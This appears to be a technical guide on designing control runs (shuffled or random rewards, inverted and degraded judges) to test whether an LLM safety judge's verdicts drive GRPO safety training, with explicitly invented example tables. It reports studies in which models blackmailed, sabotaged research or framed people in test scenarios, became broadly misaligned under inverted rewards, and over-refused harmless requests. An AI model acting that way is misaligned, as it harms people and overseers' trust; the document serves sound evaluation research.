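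The problem with coin-flip rewards is that they update the model much more often than the judge's scores do. When all eight rewards in a group are equal, they produce no update. Eight fair coin flips all agree with probability $2/2^8$, so this happens in only 0.8% of groups. With rounded scores from Jev, it happened in 92% of Llama's harmful-prompt groups. Over 300 steps with about 13 harmful prompts each, roughly 310 groups produced an update from the judge's scores. With coin flips, about 3,800 groups would have produced one, or 12 times as many.

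Each of those groups has a full-sized effect because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The squared advantages add up to $G$ in any group whose scores differ, whether they split four to four or seven to one. If the groups push the policy in random, independent directions, the typical distance it drifts grows with the square root of the number of groups, so twelve times as many groups would move it about 3.5 times as far. The Adam optimiser would reduce this difference but probably wouldn't remove it.

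Extra movement in the control run can make the judge look more useful than it was if the movement damages the model, or useless if the control model ends up safer by chance.

A weighted coin is only a partial remedy, because a real judge's flags tend to cluster on certain prompts. Suppose a judge flags half of the answers to 8% of the prompts and none of the others. It flags 4% of all answers, and all the answers get the same reward in 92% of groups. The formula for mixed groups from Chen and colleagues gives only 72% for a coin that flags 4% of answers, and 92% for a coin that flags 1%. No single weighting can therefore match both of the judge's figures.

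### Shuffling the judge's scores within each group

Shuffling avoids this problem. The judge scores all eight answers, and the training program then randomly reassigns those scores among them. If six answers passed and two failed, the group still has six advantages of +0.577 and two of −1.732, but each answer's expected advantage is zero, as it is with coin flips.

Shuffling leaves the number of passes, the size of the advantages and the silent groups unchanged, and removes only the connection between a score and the answer that earned it. This makes it the best way to test whether the judge's verdicts mattered. The proposal is based on how GRPO works, as no known safety-training study has reported such a run.

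The shuffle must sometimes return a score to its original answer. If one answer in eight has failed and the program always moves the 0 to another answer, the failed answer gets an advantage of +0.378 every time, and the control becomes a weak inverted judge. If the reward also includes a length penalty or a helpfulness score, the program should shuffle only the judge's part.

The comparison also depends on which prompts have their scores shuffled. Lee and colleagues used Jev to score harm on harmful prompts and refusals on all the others. Shuffling only the harm scores would leave a reward that still penalises refusals of harmless requests, and the control might end up less safe than the untrained model. This control is a fair comparison for the harm verdicts in that training recipe, but not for everything Jev did.

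Unlike coin flips, shuffled rewards retain some information from the judge, because updates still concentrate on the prompts where it scored the answers differently. The theorem of Mao and colleagues therefore does not apply. This information can't favour refusals or harmful answers on average, because every answer in the group has an expected advantage of zero.

The number of updates can also diverge later in the run. Suppose both policies start by refusing 80% of harmful requests and the judge makes no errors. About 83% of groups are then mixed. Once the policy with the real judge refuses 98% of the time, only 15% of its groups are mixed, while the control policy still updates on most of its own. To prevent this, a developer can store the real run's scores for each prompt and distribute them among the control policy's answers, which keeps the number of updates equal throughout. However,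 the updates then no longer fall on the prompts where the control policy is inconsistent.

Researchers who study animal learning have long used this kind of replay, which they call a yoked control. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) applied it to pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B. In a simple game, each copy answered A or B twice. One copy received a reward 90% of the time when it answered B and then A, and 10% of the time for any other pair of answers. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered.

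Both copies in each pair had learned to answer B and then A before the experiment. Across eight pairs, the copies whose rewards were linked to their answers gave this response in 98.6% of games, compared with 15.5% for their twins. The twins mostly drifted to answering A twice because starting with B carried a small penalty. Both groups received the same rewards, so the difference came from the link between rewards and answers.

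A second experiment came closer to shuffling within a group. At each update, both copies trained on the same eight prewritten answers, and each copy was rewarded for two of them. One copy was always rewarded for the B-then-A answers, and the other for two answers chosen at random. Schulz then taught both copies a new three-step task. The copy rewarded for B-then-A answers gained 8.67 percentage points more during early learning (95% interval 7.71 to 9.45) and was ahead in all 16 pairs. So an uninformative reward may also affect how fast a model learns later, which a safety test at the end of training would miss. The evidence comes from small models playing button games.

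*Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) includes a shuffled-label control for a different method, on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on the model's own answers. The paper uses correctness labels to adjust the weight of that feedback. Shuffling the labels across complete answers lowered average accuracy on three mathematics tests by 1.7 points, and reversing their role in the weighting lowered it by 3.8. One would expect this order if the labels helped. However, each variant had only one training run, and the teacher's feedback stayed informative throughout.

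### Splitting a gain into three parts

A comparison with random scores shows whether the reward's information helped, but not whether the model could have supplied that information itself. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, separates the two for mathematics. Let $a_F$ be the accuracy of the untrained model, and $a_R$, $a_S$ and $a_T$ its accuracy after training on random rewards, on the group's majority answer and on correct answers. Then

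$$a_T-a_F=\underbrace{(a_R-a_F)}_{\text{null}}+\underbrace{(a_S-a_R)}_{\text{elicitation}}+\underbrace{(a_T-a_S)}_{\text{reward design}}$$

The equation is always true because the middle terms cancel, but its labels make it useful. The null part is the effect of training without information, the elicitation part is the gain from reinforcing the model's own most common answer, and the reward-design part is what only an answer key can add. This use of "elicitation" is narrower than usual, since an answer key can also work by selecting behaviour the model already had. Gao calls $a_T-a_R$ the naive estimate of the reward's value because it combines the last two parts.

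Gao measured the parts in a simulation at five levels of prior strength, which is the chance that a model's most common answer to a problem is right. The middle columns are in percentage points.

| Prior strength | Null | Elicitation | Reward design | Naive estimate | Reward design as a share of the naive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.3 | −7.6 | 26.9 | 19.3 | 139% |
| 0.35 | −0.2 | −5.3 | 34.8 | 29.5 | 118% |
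| 0.50 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 20.7 | 28.7 | 72% |
| 0.65 | −0.2 | 17.1 | 4.8 | 21.8 | 22% |
| 0.80 | −0.2 | 11.6 | 0.7 | 12.2 | 5% |

The share exceeds 100% for weak models because their majority answer is usually wrong. Reinforcing it makes them worse, so the gain from correct rewards is larger when measured against majority rewards than against random ones. For strong models, rewarding the majority answer works nearly as well as using an answer key.

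The parts therefore depend on the starting model, and a developer can't measure them on one model and apply them to another. Gao tested this formally by varying reward type, prior strength and the removal of silent groups together. If the effects were additive, the advantage of correct rewards over majority rewards would be the same at every prior strength. The interaction was −0.089, nearly as large as the average effect of reward type (0.091) and well beyond the limit of 0.03 that Gao had set in advance. (The paper gives the ratio of these two numbers as 0.385, but they imply 0.98. The figure of 0.385 comes from dividing by the effect of prior strength instead.)

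The simulation, which represents each problem by a single number and involves no language model, is a weak guide to real training. Random rewards do almost nothing in it, but they added 21.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in Shao and colleagues' experiments. Splitting their results after 300 steps in the same way gives a null part of 21.4 points, an elicitation part of 5.7 and a reward-design part of 2.0, so the null part, which is close to zero in the simulation, makes up about three quarters of the real gain. Gao's "re-audits" of published results do not correct for this, because they are further simulations, with prior strengths chosen to resemble the models in those results.

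The simulated results also don't agree well with each other. In a separate test at a prior strength of 0.25, the elicitation part was +0.6 points, although the table has clearly negative values at 0.20 and 0.35.

Gao's first check on a real model involved no training. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered 24 grade-school problems six times each. Its answers were right 35% of the time, its majority answer was right for 46% of the problems, and at least one of its six answers was right for 71%. Gao treats these three figures as stand-ins for random, majority and correct rewards. But using an answer key to pick the right answer out of six is different from training a model to produce it, and the gain from 35% to 46%, which represents elicitation, amounts to two or three problems.

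The second version of the paper adds real GRPO runs of 80 steps on two small models. The test has 50 problems, so each one is worth two percentage points of the score.

| Model | Untrained | Random | Majority | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 44% | 44% | 48% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 50% | 48% | 46% | 52% |

Random rewards again had little effect. This is weak evidence against larger effects, because another small Qwen model in Shao and colleagues' experiments started to improve only after about 100 steps. Gao also interprets the results as confirming that elicitation helps models with a strong prior and hurts those with a weak one. For Llama, the evidence is a single problem, and the model Gao describes as weaker had the higher score before training.

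The four-way comparison is still useful for safety if the developer knows what each difference measures. The naive estimate is an unbiased measure of whether the judge's information improved the model, and is the wrong number only for deciding whether the developer needed a judge or could have rewarded the model's own majority behaviour more cheaply. In safety training, the shuffled run should replace the random one.

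Prompt labels are another easily obtained source of information. Shuffling removes their effect along with the judge's, because a label affects training only through which answers earn more reward. A developer could separate the two effects by adding a run like the one in *AlphaAlign*, which combined prompt labels with a search for refusal phrases. Any improvement the real judge makes over that run comes from its finer verdicts on individual answers.

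### Controls in published alignment training

The closest published control keeps the prompts and changes the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model with 95% standard reinforcement learning data and 5% conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. They trained a second model with the same amount of computing power on standard data alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53.

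The conversations might have caused this regardless of the reward, so Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction-following. The conversations alone were evidently not enough, because this model did not improve significantly over the standard-data model on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model trained with the trait reward improved significantly on seven.

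This is good evidence that the content of the reward mattered, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of a judge. The helpfulness reward was also informative, though about helpfulness rather than the traits, and it might have pushed against some of them. If it did, the comparison overstates what the trait reward added to the conversations. The reported error bars describe variation between test samples, not between training runs, so they can't show how much the results would differ if the training were repeated.

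The researchers checked whether the model had simply become more cautious. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. When they compared only cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. So refusals explain at most some of the gain, though this comparison may exclude the hardest cases.

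*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO training on two sets of 5,000 prompts. One set was a balanced mix of safety and general prompts. The other had only general prompts, and training on it used no safety reward. For the base version of Qwen3-4B, the general-only run ended 13.2 points less safe than the mixed run. For a version that had already learned about safety in an earlier stage, the difference was only 1.4 points, which shows how much the starting model matters. Because both the prompts and the reward changed, the comparison can't separate their effects.

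*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports an OpenAI experiment with something like an inverted judge. The researchers trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with either a grader that rewarded accurate answers or one that rewarded inaccurate answers, in health, legal advice, car maintenance and code. They repeated this with a "helpful-only" version of the model, whose training had left out safety data. They then tested the models on 44 prompts that might bring out malicious or unethical answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world.

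Rewarding inaccurate answers made the models misaligned well beyond the training subject, so it mattered which answers the grader rewarded. The effect was much stronger in the helpful-only model. When the researchers instead used supervised training on bad advice, with GPT-4o in place of o3-mini, safety training made no meaningful difference. They suggest that the model's initial behaviour may matter more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers.

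The experiment had no run with random or shuffled scores, so it can't show how much of each change came from training itself. The comparison also used each run's last checkpoint that still gave mostly coherent answers, so the runs differed in length. The results are another reason to be careful with an inverted safety judge, since rewarding harmful answers on one topic could produce a model that is harmful on many topics.

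### Lowering the judge's quality in steps

Comparing two runs shows whether the judge's information matters, but not how much of it training needs. To find out how much, a developer can weaken the judge in steps and check whether the trained models become less safe, much as medical researchers test several doses of a drug.

Shuffling scores can weaken the judge's signal in precise steps. If the training program shuffles the scores within a share $f$ of groups, newly chosen each time, the average advantage of every answer is $1-f$ times its original value. For a judge with a J of 0.70, shuffling half of the groups gives the average signal of a judge with a J of 0.35, without changing the number of passes or silent groups. Schulz proposes the same manipulation, with random rewards for a growing share of prompts, to test whether noisy graders slow a model's later learning.

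The more common approach, flipping individual scores, changes two things at once. It weakens the signal and causes updates in groups that should produce none. Comparing different judges has a similar problem, because they differ in the kinds of errors they make as well as the rate. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. This suggests a threshold between 81% and 92%, but the result might depend on which mistakes the weaker judges made.

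If safety falls steadily as $f$ rises, the model is using the verdicts, and a better judge would probably help. If safety stays high until $f$ is close to 1, a little information from the judge is enough, and money spent on a better one is unlikely to lower the attack success rate much. Only the run at $f=1$ can show that the verdicts weren't needed at all.

It also helps to record safety throughout training instead of only at the end. If random errors only slow learning, as Rad and colleagues predict, a run with half of its groups shuffled should be about as safe at step 300 as the original was at step 150. If the shuffled run settles at a lower level of safety, the errors have done more than slow learning. The predicted match between steps 300 and 150 is approximate because the shuffled groups add random movement and Adam rescales the steps.

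### Seeds and model families

With random rewards, results in mathematics varied so much between seeds that a single control run is nearly worthless. A comparison based only on which runs are safer needs at least four runs with the real judge and four with shuffled scores to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. With three of each, the six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. If the judge made no difference, the chance that every real-judge run would be safer than every shuffled run, or the reverse, is therefore 2 in 20, or 10%. With four of each, it is 2 in 70, or about 3%.

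Detecting smaller differences takes more runs. The two Llama runs that Lee and colleagues trained on Jev's probabilities ended with attack success rates of 4.0% and 15.3%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 8 points. With that much variation, a developer would need roughly ten runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Two runs are a very rough basis for this estimate, but the gap between them shows why two seeds can't settle a close comparison.

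Controls should also cover more than one model family. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of 46 studies that trained a policy used a model from the Qwen family, which has the largest known gains from random rewards. They recommend that studies routinely report random- and format-reward baselines, along with the judge's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

Lee and colleagues paid $1.60 to $2.20 in judge fees for each run that used Jev's probabilities. At that rate, the fees for five kinds of run, with four seeds each on two models, would total less than $90. Computing time for the 40 runs would cost far more.

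### Reading an invented set of results

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the comparisons work. Each training run has four seeds, and the second column gives their mean attack success rate, with the lowest and highest rates in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Run | Model A: harmful requests answered | Model A: harmless requests refused | Model B: harmful requests answered |
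|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30 | 8 | 12 |
| Coin flips | 24 (9–41) | 12 | 13 |
| Shuffled scores | 28 (24–32) | 8 | 12 |
| Format only | 29 (27–31) | 8 | 12 |
| Majority behaviour | 18 (15–21) | 5 | 4 |
| Half of groups shuffled | 11 (8–14) | 12 | 4 |
| Real judge | 8 (5–11) | 15 | 3 |
| Better judge | 7 (4–10) | 9 | 3 |
| Inverted judge | 74 (65–82) | 1 | 58 |

For model A, training with the real judge lowered attack success by 22 points. The shuffled runs lowered it by only 2 points, and their range includes the starting value, so updates without information probably did nothing. The other 20 points came from the link between the judge's scores and the answers. All four real runs were safer than all four shuffled runs, and inverting the judge made the model much worse, which also supports this.

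One of the four coin-flip runs ended at 9%, almost as safe as the average run with the real judge. A developer who had run only that control might have concluded that the judge contributed little. Results vary widely across the coin-flip runs because coin flips produce many more random updates.

The majority-behaviour reward produced 10 of the 20 points without any verdict on harm, and it reduced refusals of harmless requests. The judge therefore added 10 points beyond what model A's own tendencies could supply, but it nearly doubled refusals of harmless requests.

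Shuffling half of the groups lost only 3 of the 20 points, so a judge with half the signal would have been almost as good at reducing harmful answers. The better judge reduced them by only one more point, which is within the variation between seeds. It mainly helped by lowering needless refusals from 15% to 9%. The original judge's errors therefore mattered most on harmless requests, and a developer who looked only at attack success would have seen no reason to replace it.

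For model B, the real judge beat shuffled scores by 9 points, so its verdicts carried useful information. But the majority reward achieved 8 of those 9 points, because the model already refused most harmful requests most of the time. Based on these averages, a developer might drop the judge, unless the last point comes from prompts that the model had always answered harmfully, where the majority reward would never have produced a refusal.

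## What the changed prompts and behaviours reveal

A developer who has kept the original model can give it and the trained model the same prompts several times and compare their answers prompt by prompt. This needs no more training, and it shows which requests the model started to handle differently and how, which an average attack success rate doesn't show. The patterns can suggest whether the judge's verdicts caused a gain, although they are weaker evidence than a control run.

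### Sorting prompts by the original refusal rate

Suppose the original model refuses one harmful request 70% of the time and another 20% of the time. Training that only strengthens whatever the model already does most often is called sharpening. A simple version multiplies the log-odds of refusing by a constant. Training with an informative judge instead adds to the log-odds, because the judge scores refusals higher whichever behaviour is more common. In the table, sharpening multiplies the log-odds by three, and training with the judge multiplies the odds by ten.

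| Refusal rate before training | After sharpening | After training with an informative judge |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 93% | 96% |
| 20% | 2% | 71% |

The two kinds of training give almost the same result on the first request, so only the second request shows the difference between them. An average over many prompts can hide that difference. If four fifths of the test prompts were like the first request and one fifth like the second, sharpening alone would cut the attack success rate from 40% to about 26%, even though the model would now comply with prompts like the second nearly every time.

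No known safety study has tested this prediction. Its support comes from theory and from mathematics. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) shows that majority voting and most other rewards a model generates for itself are forms of sharpening. *TRUER* (2026) gives an example in which 18 of 32 answers agree on a wrong result and 10 are right. If GRPO rewards the majority, each of the 18 gets an advantage of +0.88 and each right answer gets −1.13. *SIMIT* (2026) derives that such a reward pushes a correct minority answer below its starting probability. Gao's simulation had the same crossover from help to harm.

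These calculations treat each prompt separately, but all prompts share the model's parameters. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) estimated that in batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own answers caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. In the same paper, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on its own majority votes. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh samples from an unchanged model would produce.

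So refusals could rise on the 20% prompt even if the judge is uninformative, because the model refuses most other harmful prompts and training strengthens refusal in general. This makes a rise on rarely refused prompts weaker evidence that the judge is informative than it appears from the table.

Errors in majority votes may also cancel out less in safety than in mathematics. Wilson and colleagues found that they mostly cancelled out in mathematics because they differed from problem to problem. When they reversed a random 20% of correct scores, the expected update still pointed in the right direction. When they chose the same share according to answer length, the expected update's cosine with the correct update fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. If a model complies with some harmful prompts most of the time, a majority reward pushes it towards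 compliance on all of those prompts, and these errors probably share a direction. Whether refusal or compliance spreads might then depend on which is more common in the batch.

Sorting also requires enough prompts with intermediate refusal rates. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) had four models each answer 876 harmful prompts 20 times, varying the random seed and the amount of sampling randomness. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label, but only 7% to 12% had fewer than 16 matching labels out of 20. At those rates, a 300-prompt test would contain about 20 to 36 prompts with clearly mixed behaviour. Many of those may be requests for copyrighted text, which were by far the least stable group in Larsen's analysis of Llama-3.1-8B.

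A small sample can put a prompt in the wrong group. If a model refuses a request half the time, it has a 14% chance of refusing at most two times out of eight. The developer would file the prompt under "rarely refused", and its refusal rate would appear to rise at the next test even if nothing had changed. To avoid this, the developer can use one set of the original model's answers to sort the prompts and another set to measure their starting refusal rates.

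### Counting changes of strategy

Shao and colleagues broke down Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains by the way the model solved each problem. They divided the MATH-500 problems into four subsets, according to whether the model used code or only plain language before and after training. The contribution of a subset $d$ is

$$C_d=\frac{\text{net right answers gained in } d}{\text{net right answers gained on the whole test}}$$

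Averaged over the five rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems where the model switched from plain language to code. For the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the figure was 78.7%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which was worse at reasoning in code, made 93.9% of its gain on problems where it switched from code to plain language.

The 58.3% average hides a large difference between rewards. Shao and colleagues' percentages for each subset imply the following net gains in correct answers, out of 500 problems, after 150 steps.

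| Strategy before and after training | Correct-answer reward | Format reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, then code | +14 | +21 | −9 |
| Code, then language | +32 | −2 | +7 |
| Language, then code | +36 | +83 | +64 |
| Language, then language | +62 | +8 | +16 |
| Total | +144 | +110 | +78 |

With random rewards, the switch to code accounts for 82% of the gain. With rewards for correct answers, it accounts for only 25%, and the largest part of the gain comes from problems that the model solved in plain language both before and after training.

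In safety, the strategies could be to refuse, to give safe help (such as a harmless alternative) and to give a harmful answer. The counts below are invented and cover 300 harmful requests.

| Before training | Refusal after | Safe help after | Harmful answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (180) | 174 | 2 | 4 |
| Safe help (30) | 18 | 11 | 1 |
| Harmful answer (90) | 62 | 8 | 20 |

Harmful answers fall from 90 to 25. Of the 65 that disappear, a net 58 become refusals and 7 become helpful and safe answers, so refusals account for 89% of the drop. The model also replaces 18 of its 30 helpful and safe answers with refusals, which the attack success rate would not show.

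If a control model trained on shuffled scores shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, the judge may mostly have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse. If only the model trained with the real judge replaces harmful answers with safe help, it probably learned something more specific from the judge's verdicts.

The main risk is mislabelled answers. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) had a language model sort answers into six types, including refusal, safe help and requests for clarification. A human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105 answers, and most of the disagreements involved safe help. An apparent move from harmful answers to safe help could therefore come from labelling errors. The answers to some prompts will also change type by chance. A developer can estimate how many by running the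 original model twice and comparing the two runs in the same kind of table.

### Do the same prompts improve under random rewards?

A developer who already has a control model trained on shuffled scores can also compare the prompts on which each model improved. If responses to a prompt become safe with both real and shuffled scores, the improvement didn't require the judge's verdicts. If they become safe only with real scores, in several runs, the improvement is more likely to have come from those verdicts.

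*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, a January 2026 study of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compares which problems improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. Accuracy rose slightly on LiveMathBench, the set of newer problems that the model could not complete from memory, and the same problems improved under all three types of reward. The researchers suggest that training improved the format of the answers or brought out abilities the model already had. That is plausible, but they don't report how many problems overlapped. Problems that a model nearly solves are also likely to improve first under any reward, so a developer should compare prompts with similar starting rates.

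The researchers ran Wu and colleagues' question-completion test before and after training on spurious rewards. On MATH-500 questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, training made it better at reproducing the missing text and the answer, but on LiveMathBench it made no clear difference to this ability.

The researchers then looked for which of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 28 successive layers were involved. They copied the trained model's internal activations into the original model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the gain this reproduced. From this and several other tests, they concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a memorised answer and that the layers from 21 onwards adapt the rest of the computation to it. Restoring the original weights in layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on the improved MATH-500 questions from 98% to 86%, and restoring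 them in layers 21 and 22 lowered it to 92%. On the corresponding LiveMathBench questions, accuracy stayed at 70% in both cases.

The researchers used this to audit individual gains. They built a detector that uses activity in layer 19 to flag questions that look memorised, then weakened 50 neurons in that layer for those questions only. The detector flagged 79 of 128 improved MATH-500 questions and none from LiveMathBench or AIME 2025. Weakening the neurons made the model fail 19 of the 128. This is good evidence that some gains depended on memorised answers, but the model still answered the other 109 correctly, so code reasoning and better formatting may also explain some of the gains.

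The improved group was supposed to contain questions that the original model got wrong, but that model got 78% of the MATH-500 group right in the layer tests. It may have missed many of these questions by chance the first time, or the test conditions may have differed. A list of prompts whose answers changed from harmful to safe could also mislead if it relied on one answer per model.

The study gives no direct evidence about safety. It covers only mathematics, and the pattern appeared in Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo. A refusal is not a memorised solution to a particular question, so the results for layers 18 to 20 don't indicate where refusals arise in a network. Safety researchers could reuse the comparison of individual prompts, but they would have to look for the mechanism again.

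### Matched harmful and harmless requests

A developer can find out whether a model has learned to recognise harm or just to refuse more by testing it on pairs of requests that look alike but differ in intent. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) compares a question about eliminating jobs at a company with one about "terminating" people the user dislikes. A general shift towards refusal makes the model more likely to refuse both, whereas a model that has learned the distinction can refuse the second more often and still answer the first.

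Lu and colleagues produced both patterns with supervised training. They first trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests. Refusals of harmful requests and of their harmless lookalikes rose together. The researchers attribute this to the similarity of the two kinds of prompt inside the model. An update that makes the model more likely to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse another, roughly in proportion to how similarly its responses to the two prompts depend on its parameters.

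They then repeated the same safety training after adding an earlier stage that pushed apart the model's internal representations of harmful requests and harmless lookalikes. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result of standard training first, then the result with the extra stage. The harmless requests come from OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
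|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72 / 81 | 72 / 83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95 / 94 | 34 / 71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 93 / 91 | 59 / 85 |

A test with only harmful requests would have slightly favoured standard training for the two larger models. Results on harmless requests show that the extra stage was much better for both. With it, Qwen2.5-7B answered more than twice as many harmless requests as with standard training and was almost as safe. The experiment shows only that safety training can raise refusals without a matching rise in over-refusal, because it didn't use GRPO or a safety judge's rewards.

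Lu and colleagues also report a large improvement on XSTest, but the extra stage used XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, so the result doesn't show that the model can separate new pairs. The same risk applies to GRPO studies whose borderline training prompts resemble the test prompts.

Besides the sensitivity index $d'$ from signal detection theory, Gupta and Tanwisuth calculate a criterion that measures how readily a model refuses:

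$$c=-\frac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

In their version, $H$ is the share of harmful requests refused and $F$ the share of harmless ones refused. A lower $c$ means the model refuses more readily. They tested 13 models with different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. The average $c$ was 0.55 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.30 with prompts that favoured refusing, and $c$ moved in the same direction for every model. The changes in $d'$ were smaller and less consistent.

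At a $d'$ of 2.4, a change in $c$ of that size would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. A few sentences of instructions can therefore produce what looks like a modest gain from safety training. Developers need to use the same system prompt before and after training and check whether $d'$ rose along with the refusal rate.

If the index counts only refusals, a model that replaces refusals of harmful requests with safe help will seem to have become worse at telling requests apart. Counting every safe response in $H$ avoids this. The value of $d'$ also depends on how difficult the requests are, so it is comparable between two models only if both answer the same requests.

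### Audits on unfamiliar cases

A model can also do well on a test because its training contained very similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Anthropic. The test placed a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. An experimental version of Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of cases.

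The researchers generated thousands of similar situations and used a language-model judge to keep only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Training on about 10,000 of these lowered the misbehaviour rate only to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values and ethics lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these transcripts lowered it to about 1%. But training on these test-like situations did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations.

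A very different dataset, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful answers, worked better. It produced the same improvement on the test as the largest set of test-like cases, and better results on the audit, with one twenty-eighth as much text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included test-like cases, had the same weakness as the narrowly trained experimental models. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

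Most of these experiments used supervised training, although Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. A GRPO run could have the same problem if its harmful prompts resembled those in HarmBench. Even if a shuffled control confirmed that the judge's verdicts caused the entire gain on HarmBench, the model might be no safer on other kinds of request. The audit separately checks how far the improvement extends.

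A good audit result can be misleading too. Kutasov and colleagues point out that their audit covers a limited set of failures and can't rule out other harmful behaviour. An audit also stops being independent if developers repeatedly use its results to choose between training methods. If a language model grades the answers, it may miss the same harms as the training judge, so people should check some of the answers that both passed, as they did in the Jev study.
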